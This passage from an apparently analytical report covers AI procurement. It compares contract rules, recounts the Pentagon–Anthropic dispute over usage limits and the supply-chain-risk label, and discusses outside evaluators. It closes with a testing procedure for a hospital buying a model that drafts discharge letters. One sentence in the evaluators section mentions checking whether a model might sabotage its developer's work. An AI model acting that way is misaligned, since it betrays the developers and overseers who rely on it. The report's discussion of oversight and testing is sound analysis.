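| M-25-22 (OMB) | Federal agencies, outside national security | The agency, or the supplier under the agency's supervision |
| M-26-04 (OMB) | Federal agencies, outside national security systems | The agency, mainly from the supplier's documents |
| GSA's clause | Suppliers whose contracts include it | The supplier keeps records; the agency may test |
| EU model clauses | Parties that choose to sign them | The public buyer, if it uses its right to audit |
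| EU financial rules | Banks and other financial companies | The bank and its regulator |
| JPMorganChase's letter | Nobody | No published check |

None of these requires formal proof, even for the software around a model, where it would be feasible. They focus on access, testing and notice, which a buyer would need before it could use a proof.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, also known since 2025 as the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits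 were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

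The department mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The department's argument was therefore more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about a planned operation.

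Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law on essential production to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

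The label has two legal bases, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

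On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority saw a risk in Anthropic's ability to influence its models. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, in reasoning quoted by MeriTalk.

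On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

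Little of the department's power over Anthropic came from being a customer. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The threat to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic was much more serious, and the California court called that part of the action a "secondary boycott". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it. A bank or hospital that is unhappy with a model has no remedy beyond not buying it.

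It is disputed whether the department's demand made anyone less safe. If Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability, the department was overriding a supplier's warning about its own product. A railway operator given such a warning would normally restrict the product's use or ask for better evidence. In the department's view, a supplier that can restrict lawful uses is a danger to the people who depend on the system during an operation.

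RATP's interests align more easily with safety because its own passengers are at risk. The people a government might watch with AI are not its customers and have no say in the purchase. A powerful buyer therefore might not use its power to protect everyone the system could harm.

The issue was wider than one contract. GSA's first draft would have given agencies a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden suppliers' safety policies. After industry objected, GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in each contract.

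### Whom the evaluators work for

A buyer without its own experts might hope to rely on the outside evaluators that AI companies have begun to give access to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to Anthropic's own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

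| | RATP's laboratory | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | RATP, the buyer | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each organisation's agreement |
| What they may publish | Whatever RATP permits, which has included few figures | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto but can redact narrowly | Independent findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
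| Who can act on the findings | RATP, by refusing the software | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can impose penalties. METR can only publish a criticism and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will respond. METR's published reviews are still of some use to buyers, who have learned more from them than an outsider could learn from RATP about the faults its laboratory found.

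But the evaluators are not accountable to buyers. They study questions such as whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, and a hospital cannot have them check whether the model correctly summarises its own patients' letters. A large buyer could ask the supplier for the unredacted reports under a confidentiality agreement, or for permission to have an evaluator examine the buyer's own use of the model. No published contract is known to include either provision.

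### A procedure for an AI buyer today

Suppose a hospital group wants a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs the patient now takes. Every step in this example also applies to other uses.

**1. Narrowing the use.** The group should buy a tool that drafts discharge letters, and keep it from giving patients advice or changing prescriptions. Railway operators have always bought for a defined function, and M-25-22 makes agencies identify likely high-impact uses before they buy. The limit is harder to keep once staff find that the tool can do other things, so the group should give it access only to the records it needs for a letter and treat any extension of its use as a new purchase.

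**2. Write testable properties.** Two of them can be exact:

sent ⇒ approved_by_clinician

for every drug in the letter: dose_in_letter = dose_in_prescribing_record

The supplier can prove both about the software around the model. The simplest way to prove the second is to have ordinary software copy the list of drugs and doses from the record, so that the model never writes it. The free text needs its own check, because the model could still mention a wrong dose there. The proof also assumes that the record is right, and it cannot show that the clinician read the letter before approving it.

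Other requirements have to be checked statistically. A clinician can judge whether a letter mentions every follow-up appointment, but nobody can prove that the model's letters always will, so the group has to set an acceptable error rate. RATP's properties, derived from hazards, are a good precedent for this step. No AI contract appears to have required a proof.

**3. The group needs access and time to re-test.** It can copy GSA's terms on access to successor models, notice of changes and tests on the deployed system. It can also adopt M-25-22's rule that test data stays hidden from the supplier. It also needs the source code of the surrounding software. RATP gets this from its suppliers, but GSA's draft did not require it.

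The length of the testing period should depend on the error rates that matter. Suppose the old model leaves out something important in 1% of letters, and the group wants to notice if the new one does so in 2%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of letters needed from each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

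which comes to roughly 2,300. If the group has already checked the old model's letters and a clinician needs five minutes for each new one, that is about 190 hours of work. One person could not finish within GSA's 15 days for a minor version, or even within the 30 for a major one. Three people probably could finish in 15 days. A group that negotiates a testing period without arranging the staff has gained very little.

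Testing also has to cover the service that clinicians will use. Zava warns that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how the finished service behaves. The hospital's service may include different instructions, search tools or filters, any of which can cause an error that the model alone would not make.

**4. Buyers can pool their expertise.** If ten hospital groups with similar letters share the checking, each needs to read only 230 letters, which takes about 19 hours. They can also share the properties and the cost of a specialist who understands the proofs. They must agree on what counts as an important omission, or their results will not be comparable. They should also remove patients' identities before sharing anything.

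Stockholm's transport company hired RATP's laboratory instead of building its own. European banks and insurers have carried out joint audits of cloud suppliers through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, and M-25-22 set up a shared library of tools and contract wording for federal agencies. AI buyers do not seem to have a permanent, jointly owned laboratory that examines each new model for them. Such a laboratory would also give them more bargaining power, although competition law may limit how far rival companies can agree on terms.

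**5. The group should keep the right to reject.** The contract should let it refuse a new version, suspend the service and withhold payment if the system fails to meet a required property. GSA's clause allows suspension, and railway buyers have delayed opening dates until suppliers repaired their software. Rejecting a model update is harder because the supplier may retire the old version. The group therefore needs either a second model that has already passed the same tests or enough staff to write the letters without AI.

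It should practise using that fallback, perhaps for a day every few months. A hospital that has dismissed everyone who used to write the letters will find it hard to reject anything a supplier offers. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, far longer than most hospitals could go without sending letters.

A small firm cannot negotiate the terms, but it can follow a reduced version of this procedure. It can choose a supplier that publishes retirement dates in advance and keep about a hundred of its past cases as a test. A test that small will reveal only large changes, because even with no failures in 100 cases, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. For more precision, it can ask its trade association to run one larger test for all its members. It can also put its own limits around the model without the supplier's permission, such as a spending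 cap on the payment card.
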